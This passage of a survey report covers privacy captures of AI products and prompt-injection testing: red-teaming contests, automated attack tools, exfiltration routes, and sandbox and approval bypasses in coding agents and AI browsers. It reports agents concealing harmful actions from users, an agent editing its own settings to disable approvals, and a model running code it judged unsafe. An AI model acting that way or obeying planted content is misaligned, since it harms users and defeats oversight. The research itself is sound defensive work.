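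Where the product allowed it, Pye repeated the list under three conditions: with telemetry (usage data sent to the maker) turned off, with it turned on, and with it turned on while the proxy blocked the addresses that received it. The agents behaved very differently:

- **Codex** contacted a single address, apart from those the tasks required. Pye found no telemetry setting to change, so Codex had only one run.
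- **Copilot** kept contacting three telemetry addresses after Pye had turned telemetry off. Some of these messages had no content, but they still carried an identifier and version numbers.
- **Gemini** made over a hundred more telemetry requests when the proxy blocked them, and tried to send about 150 times as much telemetry data. Pye guessed that it kept retrying.

The proxy stopped all of Gemini's extra data from leaving the machine. A tester who added up the attempted transfers without checking for replies would have reported a large leak that never happened. Copilot, by contrast, made far fewer requests when blocked.

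Chaser Systems sells a network filter, so it had an obvious reason to draw attention to the Copilot result, which supports its report's recommendation to use network filtering. Anyone with a proxy can check that result. All seven products have changed a good deal since 2025, so the results are more useful as examples of what to look for than as a guide to current versions.

One of Pye's captures helps resolve a later disagreement about whether Cursor uploads code when it indexes a project. Gergely wrote in 2026 that Cursor indexes the project on the user's own computer and sends its servers only embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the code. Arize found in Cursor's documentation that Cursor uploads the code in chunks, computes the embeddings on its servers and then discards the text. Pye saw complete source files go to Cursor's servers, even in privacy mode, so Arize's account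 of the upload is right for the 2025 version. The capture can't confirm that Cursor later discarded the code.

### Browser assistants and chatbot websites

Academic studies have applied the same methods to everyday products. The main peer-reviewed one, *Big Help or Big Brother?* (Vekaria, Canino and colleagues, 2025), was presented at USENIX Security and examined nine AI assistants installed as browser extensions. An earlier preprint covered ten.

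The researchers visited 20 websites with each assistant, half of them public, such as news sites, and half requiring a login, such as a university health portal. On each site they asked the assistant to summarise the page and then asked a question about it. Several assistants sent the full page to their makers' servers, even when it contained medical records. One of them, Merlin, also sent users' questions to Google Analytics and collected what users typed into forms, including a social security number on a US tax website. Another, Harpa, collected health records and private messages, although its makers stated on its page in Chrome's extension store that it didn't collect user data.

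Perplexity's assistant sent only the page's address, and Perplexity's server then fetched the page. UC Davis' *Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025) explains that the server isn't logged in as the user, so it can't see private pages. The researchers couldn't watch the server fetch the page, but inferred that it did from a reply that gave the location of the fetched file.

The researchers also tested whether the assistants built profiles of their users. They invented a wealthy young man from southern California who liked horse riding, revealed these facts through searches or visits to related pages, and then asked the assistant yes-or-no questions about him. In the control run, they revealed none of these facts.

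In the preprint's control run, two assistants, Monica and Sider, answered yes to the questions about age and interests even though nobody had told them anything. They gave exactly the same answers after the researchers had browsed ten related pages, so the browsing test is no evidence that they learned from browsing. After searches that stated the facts outright, both answered yes to all five questions, which they had not done in the control run. The control answers may have been guesses, or they may have come from earlier tests, because Vekaria and colleagues sometimes had to reuse an account and couldn't be sure that the makers had deleted its history. The preprint listed four assistants that profiled users on all five facts, while the final version lists only Monica and Sider.

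Two studies from 2026 examined chatbot websites. Jazlan and colleagues asked 20 chatbots the same question about finding a pregnancy test nearby, and 17 shared some information with an outside company. Three (Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn) sent readable parts of the conversation to Microsoft Clarity, a service that lets site owners replay a visitor's session. Private chat modes reduced this kind of sharing substantially.

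Bekos, Tsouvalas and colleagues (2026), in *Penny for Your Prompts*, tested 42 chatbot websites in May 2026 with longer sessions. They asked two questions in separate chats and then moved between the chats. This matters because many chatbots give a conversation a short title after the first question, summarising what the user asked. Advertising and analytics scripts routinely read the title of a web page, such as a news headline, and send it to their owners. On a chatbot website, the title can reveal a medical worry.

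| What reached advertising or analytics companies | General chatbots (25 tested) | Education, health and legal chatbots (17 tested) |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation title | 13 | 8 |
| The user's exact words | 4 | 5 |
| Title or exact words, and also the user's email address | 11 | 8 |
| Conversation and email address, both to the same company | 8 | 7 |

The right-hand column slightly overstates the number of products, because it counts two modes of one chatbot, iAsk, as separate leaks.

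The two studies disagree about Genspark, SeaArt and ChatOn, which Bekos and colleagues don't list among the sites that leaked a user's exact words. The sites may have changed between the tests, or the text may have been present in compressed form, which a search would miss unless the researchers unpacked the data first. These products change so often that it may be too late to find out which explanation is right.

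A network capture can show the title being sent to Google, for example, but not which user action triggered the transfer or how the script obtained the title. Bekos and colleagues therefore used a modified browser that logs every script's activity, and tested five actions, such as scrolling and deleting a chat, in separate sessions.

Accounts registered with a Gmail address sent 24% of their requests to trackers, compared with 19% for other accounts. The researchers ran only one session for each setup, so they said that it would take a dedicated study to confirm the difference.

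### What traffic cannot show

Once data reaches a server, the tester can't see how long the company keeps it, and the company can change that period without altering the traffic. According to Axios, Anthropic began keeping user data for 30 days when it released its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, even though several business customers had zero-retention agreements.

Testers can sometimes test for retention indirectly, by telling a product a made-up fact and asking about it in a later session. If the product answers correctly, the fact was stored somewhere, but that may not have been on the server. For example, Harpa and the Copilot browser extension stored the user's whole chat history in the browser and sent it with each new question.

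A proxy also can't show how a company later uses the data it receives. Pye turned on the option that let OpenAI train on Codex conversations and saw no change in the traffic. Cursor's telemetry also looked the same in its privacy mode and its data-sharing mode. Those settings may well have worked, but the traffic can't confirm that the companies honored them.

Processing on the server can also hide where data ends up. Jazlan and colleagues found that Microsoft's Copilot website sent its Clarity data to a Copilot address, and that some of ChatGPT's messages to its own website contained fields associated with two outside analytics services. In both cases the browser contacted only the chatbot's maker, so a tester could not see whether the maker's server passed the data on.

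A clean capture can also go out of date without warning. ChatGPT and Grok removed their trackers between the two stages of Bekos and colleagues' study, and a company could add them just as quietly. Recording the program's exact version does not guard against such changes, as the Grok Build switch showed.

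## Testing at scale with contests and automated attack tools

Brave showed that a planted comment could hijack Comet, but not how often the attack worked or whether rival browsers had the same weakness. Answering such questions takes far more attempts than a small team can make by hand, so testers run public contests in which everyone attacks the same agents, or use programs to write the attacks.

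### The testing loop

Contests and automated tools repeat the same steps. The organisers write a scenario that specifies the user's task, where an attacker could put text, and what harmful action counts as success. For the mail assistant, the task might be to check for urgent messages, the attacker's text might be in a marketing email, and the harmful action might be to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. A person or a program then writes an attempt, and a judge decides whether it worked. The system records the result so that later attempts can build on it.

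Automated tools usually use a language model as the attacker. Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AutoPI*, describe one that needs only black-box access. It starts from a published list of 132 ways to construct an injection, and the attacker model writes an injection of each kind for the scenario. The tool then reworks the ones that fail, using comments from a second model. Other tools train the attacker by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the model to produce more attempts like the ones that succeeded.

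*GPT-Red* (2026) reports that OpenAI built its own automated attacker because existing methods didn't scale and its latest models had saturated the common robustness tests. CAISI similarly says it holds contests because a model can resist every attack in a fixed set and still fail against an attacker who changes approach.

### Where judging goes wrong

Nobody can read hundreds of thousands of transcripts, so software usually judges them. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that used two judges in most scenarios. One was a program that compared the agent's actions with the specified harmful action. The other was a language model that scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10, mainly on whether it hid the attack from the user.

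These judges make different mistakes. The program detects only the actions its developers anticipated, so it could pass an agent that did equal harm in some other way. The language model handles varied actions better, but someone has to choose the passing score. The organisers set it at 7 from experience with earlier contests and didn't tune it on the new data. An injection that misleads the agent can also mislead a judge model, so the organisers first removed the attacker's text from the transcript, which should prevent most such errors.

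A judge's errors do more damage in an automated tool, because when the judge wrongly accepts some phrasing, the tool keeps it and produces more like it. Damianakis and Psounis limit this risk by using a model's comments only to improve attempts. A separate checker, usually a program, decides whether an attempt succeeded.

Human review helps mostly by correcting wrong rejections. In a 2025 contest, software judged first and government experts ruled on appeals. Entrants had prize money at stake, so they had a reason to appeal a wrong rejection but not a success they hadn't earned.

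A reported success rate depends as much on what is counted as on the judge. In the contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, entrants made 271,588 attempts and, after seeing the replies, submitted 67,634 of them for judging. Of these, 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions. The published rates are based on attempts, so every unsubmitted attempt counts as a failure.

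### The 2025 contest

Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security testing, ran the first of its two large agent contests with UK AISI from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Zou, Lin and colleagues report in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on agents built from 22 models, across 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded, and every model failed in every scenario. The prizes totalled $171,800.

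The agents had simulated tools and written rules. One was a medical clerk with the records of 100 patients and orders not to show one patient's records to another. Other scenarios asked for forbidden content such as scams, which is closer to jailbreaking than to the security testing described here. Entrants could type an attack as the user or plant it in content the agent would read, and planting worked far better:

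| Goal of the attack | Typed by the user | Planted in content |
|---|---|---|
| Reveal confidential data | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Adopt a forbidden objective | 7.0% | not reported |
| Produce forbidden content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Take a forbidden action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

These are shares of user sessions, and a session can contain many attempts. The overall rate was 12.7% of sessions but about 3.4% of attempts. The two columns may also cover different tasks, so the comparison between them is rough.

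Zou (2025) described the same contest in a later talk, *Current State of AI Agent Security*, but gave totals that suggest a larger event: 50 agents, models from 10 developers, more than 2 million attempts and 60,000 violations. It was the same event because he gave the same name and said it ran for a month earlier that year with UK AISI's support. The paper's counts are the better ones to use because they match a snapshot that Gray Swan (2025) published just after the contest. Zou also said that one chat in 25 produced a violation, but the rate is one in 29 by the paper's totals and one in 33 by his own.

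After the contest, Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models, including two that weren't in the contest. One attack per scenario broke 20–60% of the scenarios, depending on the model, and ten per scenario broke nearly all of them on most models. These rates are high partly because every attack had already worked on at least one model. They apply to an attacker who has a collection of proven attacks, and are weak evidence of how often a new attempt succeeds.

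### The 2026 follow-up

The follow-up, reported by Dziemian and colleagues in March 2026, used only planted instructions and defined success more strictly. The agent had to take the harmful action and, in nearly every scenario, also give the user a final answer that didn't reveal it. Over three weeks, 464 people attacked 13 models in 41 scenarios. The agent used tools such as mail or shopping in 18 scenarios, wrote code in 15, and operated a screen with a mouse and keyboard in 8.

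Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Entrants broke Opus in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results and Gemini in all 37.

These rates are lower than the hijacking rates because they count only attacks that the model also hid. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those. Opus took it in about 2% and concealed it in a quarter of those. If an assistant leaks a user's private mail, the data is exposed whether or not the assistant mentions it, so the hijacking rates are more relevant for many purposes.

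In a summary for Gray Swan, Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*, warns that even 0.5% is serious because a deployed agent may read thousands of outside items a day. That mixes two things up. The 0.5% is a share of deliberate attacks, not of ordinary emails. The better reason for concern is that an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts would be:

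1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Real attempts aren't independent, though, and nobody broke Opus in 24 of the 37 scenarios, so the true chance depends heavily on the task.

The contest is better evidence about how the models compare. Gray Swan hid the models' names, and most models had between 130 and 160 attackers each, so luck or uneven attention is unlikely to explain a seventeenfold gap. Small gaps are less reliable because a few skilled entrants produced a large share of the successes. The models' general ability was only weakly correlated with the success rate (−0.31), and this correlation isn't statistically significant with 13 models.

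These are all 2025 models, and their makers have since released newer ones. Gray Swan planned to repeat the contest every quarter. Kahn (2026) reported in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company relaunched its platform for agents in October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. Automated tests give some evidence about later models. In November 2026, Damianakis and Psounis reported that AutoPI had broken more than 70% of its scenarios in one common set of test tasks. Claude Haiku 5.5 was the most resistant model they tried, but some attacks still succeeded against it.

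### Whether attacks transfer

To see whether attacks on one model work on others, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models and two more. Attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models 44–81% of the time. But attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, never worked on Opus and worked 1% of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Zou and colleagues had seen the same pattern a year earlier and found that models from one developer tended to share weaknesses. The direction of transfer therefore seems well supported, but its size is less certain because only 44 of the rerun attacks came from Opus. Entrants could also reuse an attack across models, so some of those 44 may have worked on weaker models before anyone tried them on Opus.

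A failed transfer is also weak evidence that a model is immune. Each attack ran only once per model, and many failed even when rerun on the model they had originally broken.

### Many successes, one technique

The number of successful attacks can grow without anyone finding a new weakness. Reinforcement learning rewards an attacker model for each success, so once the model has found one technique that works, the easiest way to earn more reward is to reword that technique for other tasks. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Waterloo, Zhejiang and KTH, examined how this affects a defence built from the attacks.

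The researchers ran two existing attack tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, on the same 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model to resist PISmith's attacks and another to resist RL-Hammer's, and attacked both copies with three methods that neither tool had used. The most successful method hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's larger set in 19 of 40 tasks, and the other copy in 11.

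They repeated the comparison with a second model, Llama-8B, and with a simpler kind of training in which the model imitates correct behaviour. They also built a third tool, PIPETTE-Red, which earns extra reward when a successful attack uses an unfamiliar technique. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, in which the trained model was still open to hijacking:

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE-Red's attacks |
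|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama-8B, imitation | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith had the larger set in every row, but it differs greatly from RL-Hammer only in the first. The other rows differ by one or two tasks, once in PISmith's favour. Even the difference between 19 and 11 is uncertain with so few tasks. The two rates differ by 20 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −1 to 41 if the samples are treated as independent. Both copies faced the same tasks, so a task-by-task comparison could be more precise. The team also chose tasks on which simple attacks had already hijacked the untrained Qwen3-4B, so none of these rates applies to ordinary use.

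The results for PIPETTE-Red are more consistent, with the lowest number in every row. It also found the most attacks, 8,299 on Qwen3-4B, and training on them gave the best protection, so using more attacks did no harm in itself. PISmith's extra attacks seem to have added little. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) summarised the study as showing that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, which does not fit the PIPETTE-Red result.

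To find out why, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. They grouped the descriptions into recurring techniques and measured how well these techniques explained a separate family of attacks, on a scale from 0 to 1. On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 and PISmith's stopped improving early in the run, while PIPETTE-Red's reached about 0.60. The two older tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, encourage varied wording rather than varied techniques. RL-Hammer's developers had found that it could meet this requirement by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text.

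This fits the idea that the older tools reused a few techniques. However, another language model assigned the scores, and nobody has checked them against human judgement. He and colleagues don't claim that repetition is the only cause, and the tools also differed in how they sampled attacks.

Other experiments support the same conclusion. Damianakis and Psounis cite one in which developers added generated attacks, most of them variations on two templates, to a model's training. The success rate of an unfamiliar kind of attack then rose from 25.7% to 30.7%. In another, a search that only refined promising attacks had a higher success rate than one that only explored (45.5% versus 40.0%) but found fewer distinct vulnerabilities (24 versus 81).

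Damianakis and Psounis report how many techniques worked as well as how often attacks succeeded. Against the open model Qwen3.6-35B, AutoPI succeeded with more than 90% of the techniques on its list, and no rival tool passed 65%. The measure favours AutoPI, which works through that same list, but it is useful because a tool can succeed more often with fewer techniques. One rival, CtH, did so, with a higher success rate than AutoPI for the same amount of computing.

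People repeat themselves too. In the 2026 contest, one entrant submitted 63 nearly identical successful attacks that presented the conversation as a simulation. They worked in 21 scenarios and on 9 models. The organisers removed only exact duplicates, so each rewording counted as a new success. This weakens Dziemian's conclusion that the steady flow of successes showed no sign of a plateau. Entrants could keep breaking the models, but they may have been reusing old discoveries.

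### The missing product

To compare models fairly, organisers have to test them all under the same conditions, which differ from a product's. In the 2026 contest, entrants could see the whole conversation before writing an attack and knew exactly which action to trigger. Gray Swan asked vendors to switch off their filters, and most of the models ran without the step-by-step reasoning that products often use. Some of these choices favoured the attacker, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their attack success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks.

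Simulated environments may also change how a model behaves. Attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time in the coding scenarios, which the organisers based on records of real coding sessions, and 4.8% of the time in the tool scenarios, where a language model often made up the tools' replies. Dziemian and colleagues suspect that realism explains part of the gap, perhaps because the coding sessions resembled the models' safety training.

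An automated attacker trained against one developer's models can also bias comparisons with other models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test with Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker, on 85 recorded agent sessions. Shade had trained against Claude models, so the report advises caution in comparing Shade's results across models. Attacks that work on Claude may work less well on other models, making those models look safer than they are.

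The larger limitation is that contests don't test the software around the model. Brave's testers had to find the route from a Reddit comment to the user's Gmail themselves. A contest scenario supplies the route in advance, so entrants can't discover that a product has one it shouldn't. They also couldn't have found an approval that outlasts its task, or an upload like Grok Build's. Automated tests can cover this software, and one test of McKinsey's AI platform found ordinary software flaws. But a model's attack success rate in a contest can't be assumed to hold for a product that contains it, because the product will have its own filters and permissions.

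## Weaknesses found in how agents treat content, tools and approval

Testers who examined complete products in 2025 and 2026 kept finding the same weaknesses in different products. The table groups these weaknesses into six classes and illustrates each with the mail assistant.

| Weakness | Cause | What could happen in the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Outside content obeyed as instruction | Commands and data reach the model as one sequence of text | A stranger's email gets the assistant to search for private messages |
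| Unguarded ways out for data | The maker treats some outgoing requests as harmless | The assistant loads an image, and the request carries private text to an attacker |
| Tools with too much power | The maker gives the agent broad abilities for narrow tasks | An assistant that only has to write a summary can also change the account's settings |
| Approval that doesn't inform | The prompt leaves out what the action will really do | The user approves a reply without seeing that it also goes to a stranger |
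| Weak isolation of code | Code that the agent runs can reach other systems | Code for sorting attachments can read other customers' files |
| Lasting changes to memory | The agent saves notes without checking where they came from | One email affects every later conversation |

### The Month of AI Bugs

Johann Rehberger's August 2025 reports are the broadest collection of these findings from a single tester. He concentrated on coding agents, which read strangers' code and bug reports and can run commands on a developer's machine. *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), the announcement on his blog Embrace The Red, reports that every coding agent he reviewed had vulnerabilities.

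Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts. Most cover coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Google's Jules, Amazon's Q Developer and Kiro, Cursor, Windsurf, Devin, OpenHands, Amp and Cline. Others cover ChatGPT, the general-purpose agent Manus and agents that write research reports. Going by their titles, 12 posts are about leaked data, 7 are about attackers running commands or taking remote control, and 4 are about instructions that people can't see.

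According to Embrace The Red's *Hijacking Windsurf*, Rehberger starts with a product's hidden instructions because they name the tools an attacker might trigger. In the conference talk *Agentic ProbLLMs*, Rehberger (2025) adds that he asks whether each tool runs without the user's consent and how much harm it could do. Part of Claude Code is installed on the user's own machine, so he also searched its program files for the list of commands that needed no approval. That goes a little beyond black-box testing, though any customer could have done the same.

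His paper on the project, also called *Agentic ProbLLMs* (2026), counts more than two dozen previously unknown vulnerabilities. It draws a common sequence from them, which Rehberger named the AI Kill Chain:

1. **Prompt injection**: the agent reads content that an attacker wrote.
2. **Confused deputy**: the agent has the user's authority and uses it for the attacker.
3. **Automatic tool invocation**: the agent carries out the action without asking anyone.

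Willison reports that his lethal trifecta inspired the kill chain. The trifecta lists the capabilities that make data theft possible, whereas the kill chain also covers attacks that steal nothing, such as opening the user's machine to outside control. The kill chain's third step is the easiest for a maker to prevent, by requiring approval.

To show how far such flaws could reach, Rehberger built a demonstration virus that spread from one code project to another through the agents GitHub Copilot, Amp, Amazon Q and Kiro. He added an approval step to the virus so that it couldn't escape.

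A series of demonstrations shows how widespread the flaws were, but not how often an attack on any one product would succeed. Results from another researcher, Ari Marzouk, also suggest that few products were safe. According to BeyondMachines, he found over 30 flaws in more than 10 AI coding tools during a six-month investigation, with at least one in every tool he tested. The findings led to 24 CVEs, which are public identifiers for specific software vulnerabilities.

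### Content that agents obey or believe

The Hacker News (2025), a round-up of Marzouk's and related research, describes a flaw in Antigravity, Google's coding tool. A malicious web page could get the tool's Gemini model to collect passwords and private code from the developer's workspace, then send them out through a browser the agent controlled.

Such attacks are hard to avoid because reading outside content is often the task itself. The AI Now Institute points out that people who use an agent to check whether a stranger's code is safe expose themselves to the risk they wanted to detect.

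Makers have trained models to ignore commands in content, and added filters to catch them. But an agent can ignore every planted command and still believe a planted lie. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, separate the two problems formally. Suppose *I* stands for the instructions from the maker and user, *T* for data the agent can rely on (such as a sender's address), *U* for data that anyone could have written (such as the body of an email), and *A* for the attacker's addition to *U*. With an injected instruction, the model behaves as if *A* were part of *I*:

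model(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ model(*I* + *A*, *T*, *U*)

With injected data, it behaves as if *A* were part of *T*:

model(*I*, *T*, *U* + *A*) ≈ model(*I*, *T* + *A*, *U*)

The model in the mail assistant might mistake the body of a stranger's email for a second email from the user's colleague. The assistant would then do what the user asked, but attribute the stranger's text to the colleague. A rough imitation of the separators between emails can be enough to cause this, because the model infers where each email ends. Ordinary software separates emails by fixed rules, so only an exact imitation could fool it.

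Choi and colleagues tested injected data attacks on six models. The attacks succeeded in 31.3–43.3% of tests with data in JSON, a common data format, and in 33.3–100% with data from web pages. They also tested leading defences for agents. Injected instructions got past these defences at most 0.7% of the time, but injected data did so up to 50% of the time in the worst case. Most of the defences failed to stop injected data reliably.

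The attack also worked on released products. It got Claude in Chrome and Antigravity to click on whatever the attacker chose. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI treated a stranger's comment as coming from a project's maintainer and ran harmful commands as a result. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports but may not have fixed the problem.

These results fit the earlier test of Databricks' agent, which resisted nearly every hijack but usually accepted forged policy documents. A tester who plants only commands would miss this weakness. Addressing it calls for more trust boundaries, the points where software should check data before relying on it. Separating instructions from data isn't enough if the agent can't tell which data is reliable.

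Businesses as well as criminals plant instructions for AI agents. *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that in December 2026 Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending visiting agents prompts that asked for data from the user's machine. The company had used the prompts to counter abuse. This is evidence that agents encounter such text on ordinary commercial sites, but not that they follow it.

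### Ways out that nobody guarded

Makers of AI agents tend to guard tools that obviously send data, such as email, and to overlook tools that seem only to read it. Windsurf's tool for reading web pages, for example, ran without approval. Requesting a page sends its address to the server, so an attacker could steal private data by having the agent put it in the address.

To guard against this, ChatGPT displayed images only from approved domains, but one of them belonged to a cloud service where anyone can rent storage. An attacker could therefore use an approved address to collect a user's chat history and memories. Rehberger reports that OpenAI has fixed this flaw.

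Claude Code had a similar flaw in how it handled commands. It asked for approval before running most commands but ran a short list without asking, and some of those normally contacted outside servers. Embrace The Red's *Claude Code* explains that an attacker could use them to steal passwords and keys from a developer's machine. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025), an entry in the vulnerability database of Spain's national cybersecurity institute, attributes the flaw to "an overly broad allowlist of safe commands". The commands were safe in that they couldn't damage the machine, but whoever chose them seems not to have considered what they sent. Anthropic fixed the flaw in June 2025, and Amazon fixed the same one in Q Developer.

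Closing one route helps little if an agent has several. Rehberger counted five in Devin: images, typed commands, web browsing, connections to other services, and a tool that made the agent's machine reachable from the internet.

### More power than the task needs

Browsers with built-in agents are the clearest recent examples of excess power. Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* describes attacks on five of them: Claude in Chrome, Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, and Copilot in Microsoft's Edge. Zenity presented the research at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, according to CTech's *Israeli researchers uncover zero-click attacks targeting AI browsers*.

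Each browser gave its agent some ability that browser makers had spent years denying to websites. As Bargury (2026), in *PleaseFix*, sums up:

- **Claude** could run code on any website.
- **Comet** could open files on the user's computer.
- **Gemini and Edge** could reach other programs running on that computer.
- **Atlas** could carry data between sites that are supposed to stay separate, as Comet did in Brave's test.

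In Zenity's demonstration, a user asked Claude to summarise their inbox, which contained one malicious email. The attack stole the user's mail, shared their entire Google Drive, and took over their Slack, X and Claude accounts. Summarising an inbox requires none of the capabilities the attack used. The attack also worked in a mode where Claude is supposed to ask before acting.

Zenity sells security for AI agents, and its account, like Brave's, omits the number of attempts. Bargury calls the underlying capabilities "design choices, not vulnerabilities". As design choices, they are hard to fix because a maker can't remove one without removing a feature.

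Some agents could expand their own permissions. GitHub Copilot could write files in a project without asking, including one that held its own settings. A planted instruction could therefore make it turn off its approval prompts and run any command. Microsoft fixed this in August 2025. Rehberger found the same flaw in Amp and Kiro, and warned that when two agents work on one project, each may be able to change the other's settings.

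### Approval prompts that hide the action

User approval can stop an attack only if the user knows what the agent is about to do. *GhostApproval*, published by the cloud security company Wiz in July 2026, tested this on six coding assistants. Wiz prepared a project in which a harmless-looking file name pointed to a sensitive file elsewhere on the developer's machine. A user who let the assistant edit that file could give an attacker access to the whole machine.

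| Product | What the user could do | Status when Wiz published |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer | Undo the change afterwards | Fixed |
| Claude Code | Approve it first, with the real target hidden | Report rejected, but newer versions warn the user |
| Augment | Nothing, because it never asked | No fix reported |
| Cursor | Approve it first, with the real target hidden | Fixed |
| Google Antigravity | Approve it first, with the real target hidden | Fixed |
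| Windsurf | Reject the change afterwards | No fix reported |

Claude Code's model identified the sensitive file in its reasoning, but the approval prompt showed the user only the harmless name. The software didn't pass on what the model had found, so a more capable model wouldn't have fixed the fault.

Anthropic told Wiz that the case fell outside its threat model, since the user had chosen to trust the project and then approved the edit. Wiz objected that people can't meaningfully consent to an action when the prompt misdescribes it. Wiz has the better argument about the edit itself, because a user who trusts a folder still doesn't know what approving a particular prompt will do.

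Anthropic later said that it had added a warning for this situation in version 2.1.32, nine days before Wiz sent its report, but Wiz lists a later version, 2.1.42, as affected. If both are right, the warning existed but didn't appear in Wiz's test. Wiz confirms that versions from 2.1.173 onwards warn the user.

Trail of Bits also got past human approval in three agent platforms besides these six products, and ran its own commands on them.

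Claude Code's auto mode, which removes most approval prompts, became the default in August 2026. The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code* reports that Rehberger got an attacker's code to run after the user had asked only for a summary of a web page. He tried three variants of the attack five times each, and each variant succeeded three or four times (60–80%).

This result and Trajectory Labs' test, in which every injection attempt against auto mode failed, can both be right, although they seem to conflict. Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, offers a likely explanation. He first described Rehberger's attack as prompt injection but then accepted a reader's correction that Claude had never followed a planted instruction. The website created a misleading situation, and Claude chose each step itself. A set of injection scenarios might well not include an attack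 like that.

In a few runs, Claude noticed the harmful program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Anthropic told Rehberger that auto mode was working as designed and was a convenience feature, not a security guarantee. Willison and Rehberger conclude that people should run unattended coding agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited network access and no passwords.

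### IBM's two penetration tests

Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Silently Fixed Claude Code Null-Byte Sandbox Escape* describes a flaw that, from October 2025 until March 2026, let code in Claude Code's sandbox connect to forbidden addresses. An attacker could have combined the flaw with a planted comment to expose developers' passwords.

IBM Research found much weaker isolation in two commercial products. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes the 2025 tests without naming the products. Most earlier research had looked at open-source agents, and the team wanted to know whether companies with formal security reviews did better.

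The first product was an assistant for fixing bugs in projects on GitHub, a site where developers share code. When a developer put a special tag on a bug report, the assistant read the report, found the relevant code and proposed a fix. IBM considered two attackers. One was an outsider who could view the code and post bug reports but couldn't change anything. The other was a project owner who might use the assistant to get into other people's projects or the servers that ran it.

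The outsider could damage the project by filing false bug reports. When a report contradicted the code, the assistant often relied on the report, which could lead it to propose harmful corrections. Both attackers could also run their own commands on the assistant's servers. From there, the testers connected to an outside machine and reached internal storage that held copies of other customers' projects. They did this on a separate copy of the product, so real customers weren't at risk.

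The testers had the source code and a diagram of the servers, so this was not a black-box test. Eykholt and colleagues say the access only saved time, since an outsider could have learned much the same by using the assistant. That is plausible, because the assistant posted detailed comments even after failed attacks, and an attacker could have practised on their own project and used those comments to improve.

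The second product was a platform on which customers built their own chatbot agents. IBM asked whether an attacker with an ordinary customer account could break out of the space the platform provided. It ignored the possibility that a customer might build a harmful agent.

Two features made that easy. One let the model write and run code. When the testers asked for code that would open a connection to an outside machine, the model recognised it as potentially unsafe but ran it anyway. The other let customers run their own code without involving the model, so its safety training made no difference. The environment did not limit outgoing connections, and it contained certificates and the addresses of internal services. Some data also remained after a session ended, so one customer might have been able to read another's files.

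IBM then asked the development teams which protections they had relied on. There were three main ones:

- **User approval.** The GitHub assistant's team said that a developer who tagged a bug report was consenting to "any and all actions performed by the agent". Text that human reviewers couldn't see but the agent could read defeated this protection.
- **Command filters.** The assistant compared each command with lists of allowed and forbidden ones. The allowed list came from the commands that the agent had used most in benchmark tests, and some of those could be used to start other programs.
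- **Existing cloud security.** The servers had monitoring that had worked for ordinary applications. It didn't flag the agent's actions because they came from a trusted internal service and not from an outside address.

The monitoring failure is the least obvious of the three. An agent can write new code in response to a stranger's text, so it needs closer monitoring than a trusted ordinary application, which does only what its programmers wrote. Eykholt and colleagues compare such an agent to an insider whom an attacker can control, as does Rehberger in Ethiack's *Agentic Problems and the Rise of Zombie AIs*.

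These two products show that formal review doesn't reliably remove such faults, but two are too few to show how common the faults are in commercial agents. IBM reported its findings to the companies, but the paper doesn't describe any fixes.

### Memory that outlasts the attack

An attack that changes an agent's memory can keep working after the malicious content has gone. Rehberger found that Windsurf's tool for saving memories didn't need the user's approval. Embrace The Red's *Windsurf* explains that an attacker could therefore store false information or instructions that would affect later conversations. OpenAI had dealt with the same kind of attack on ChatGPT a year earlier.

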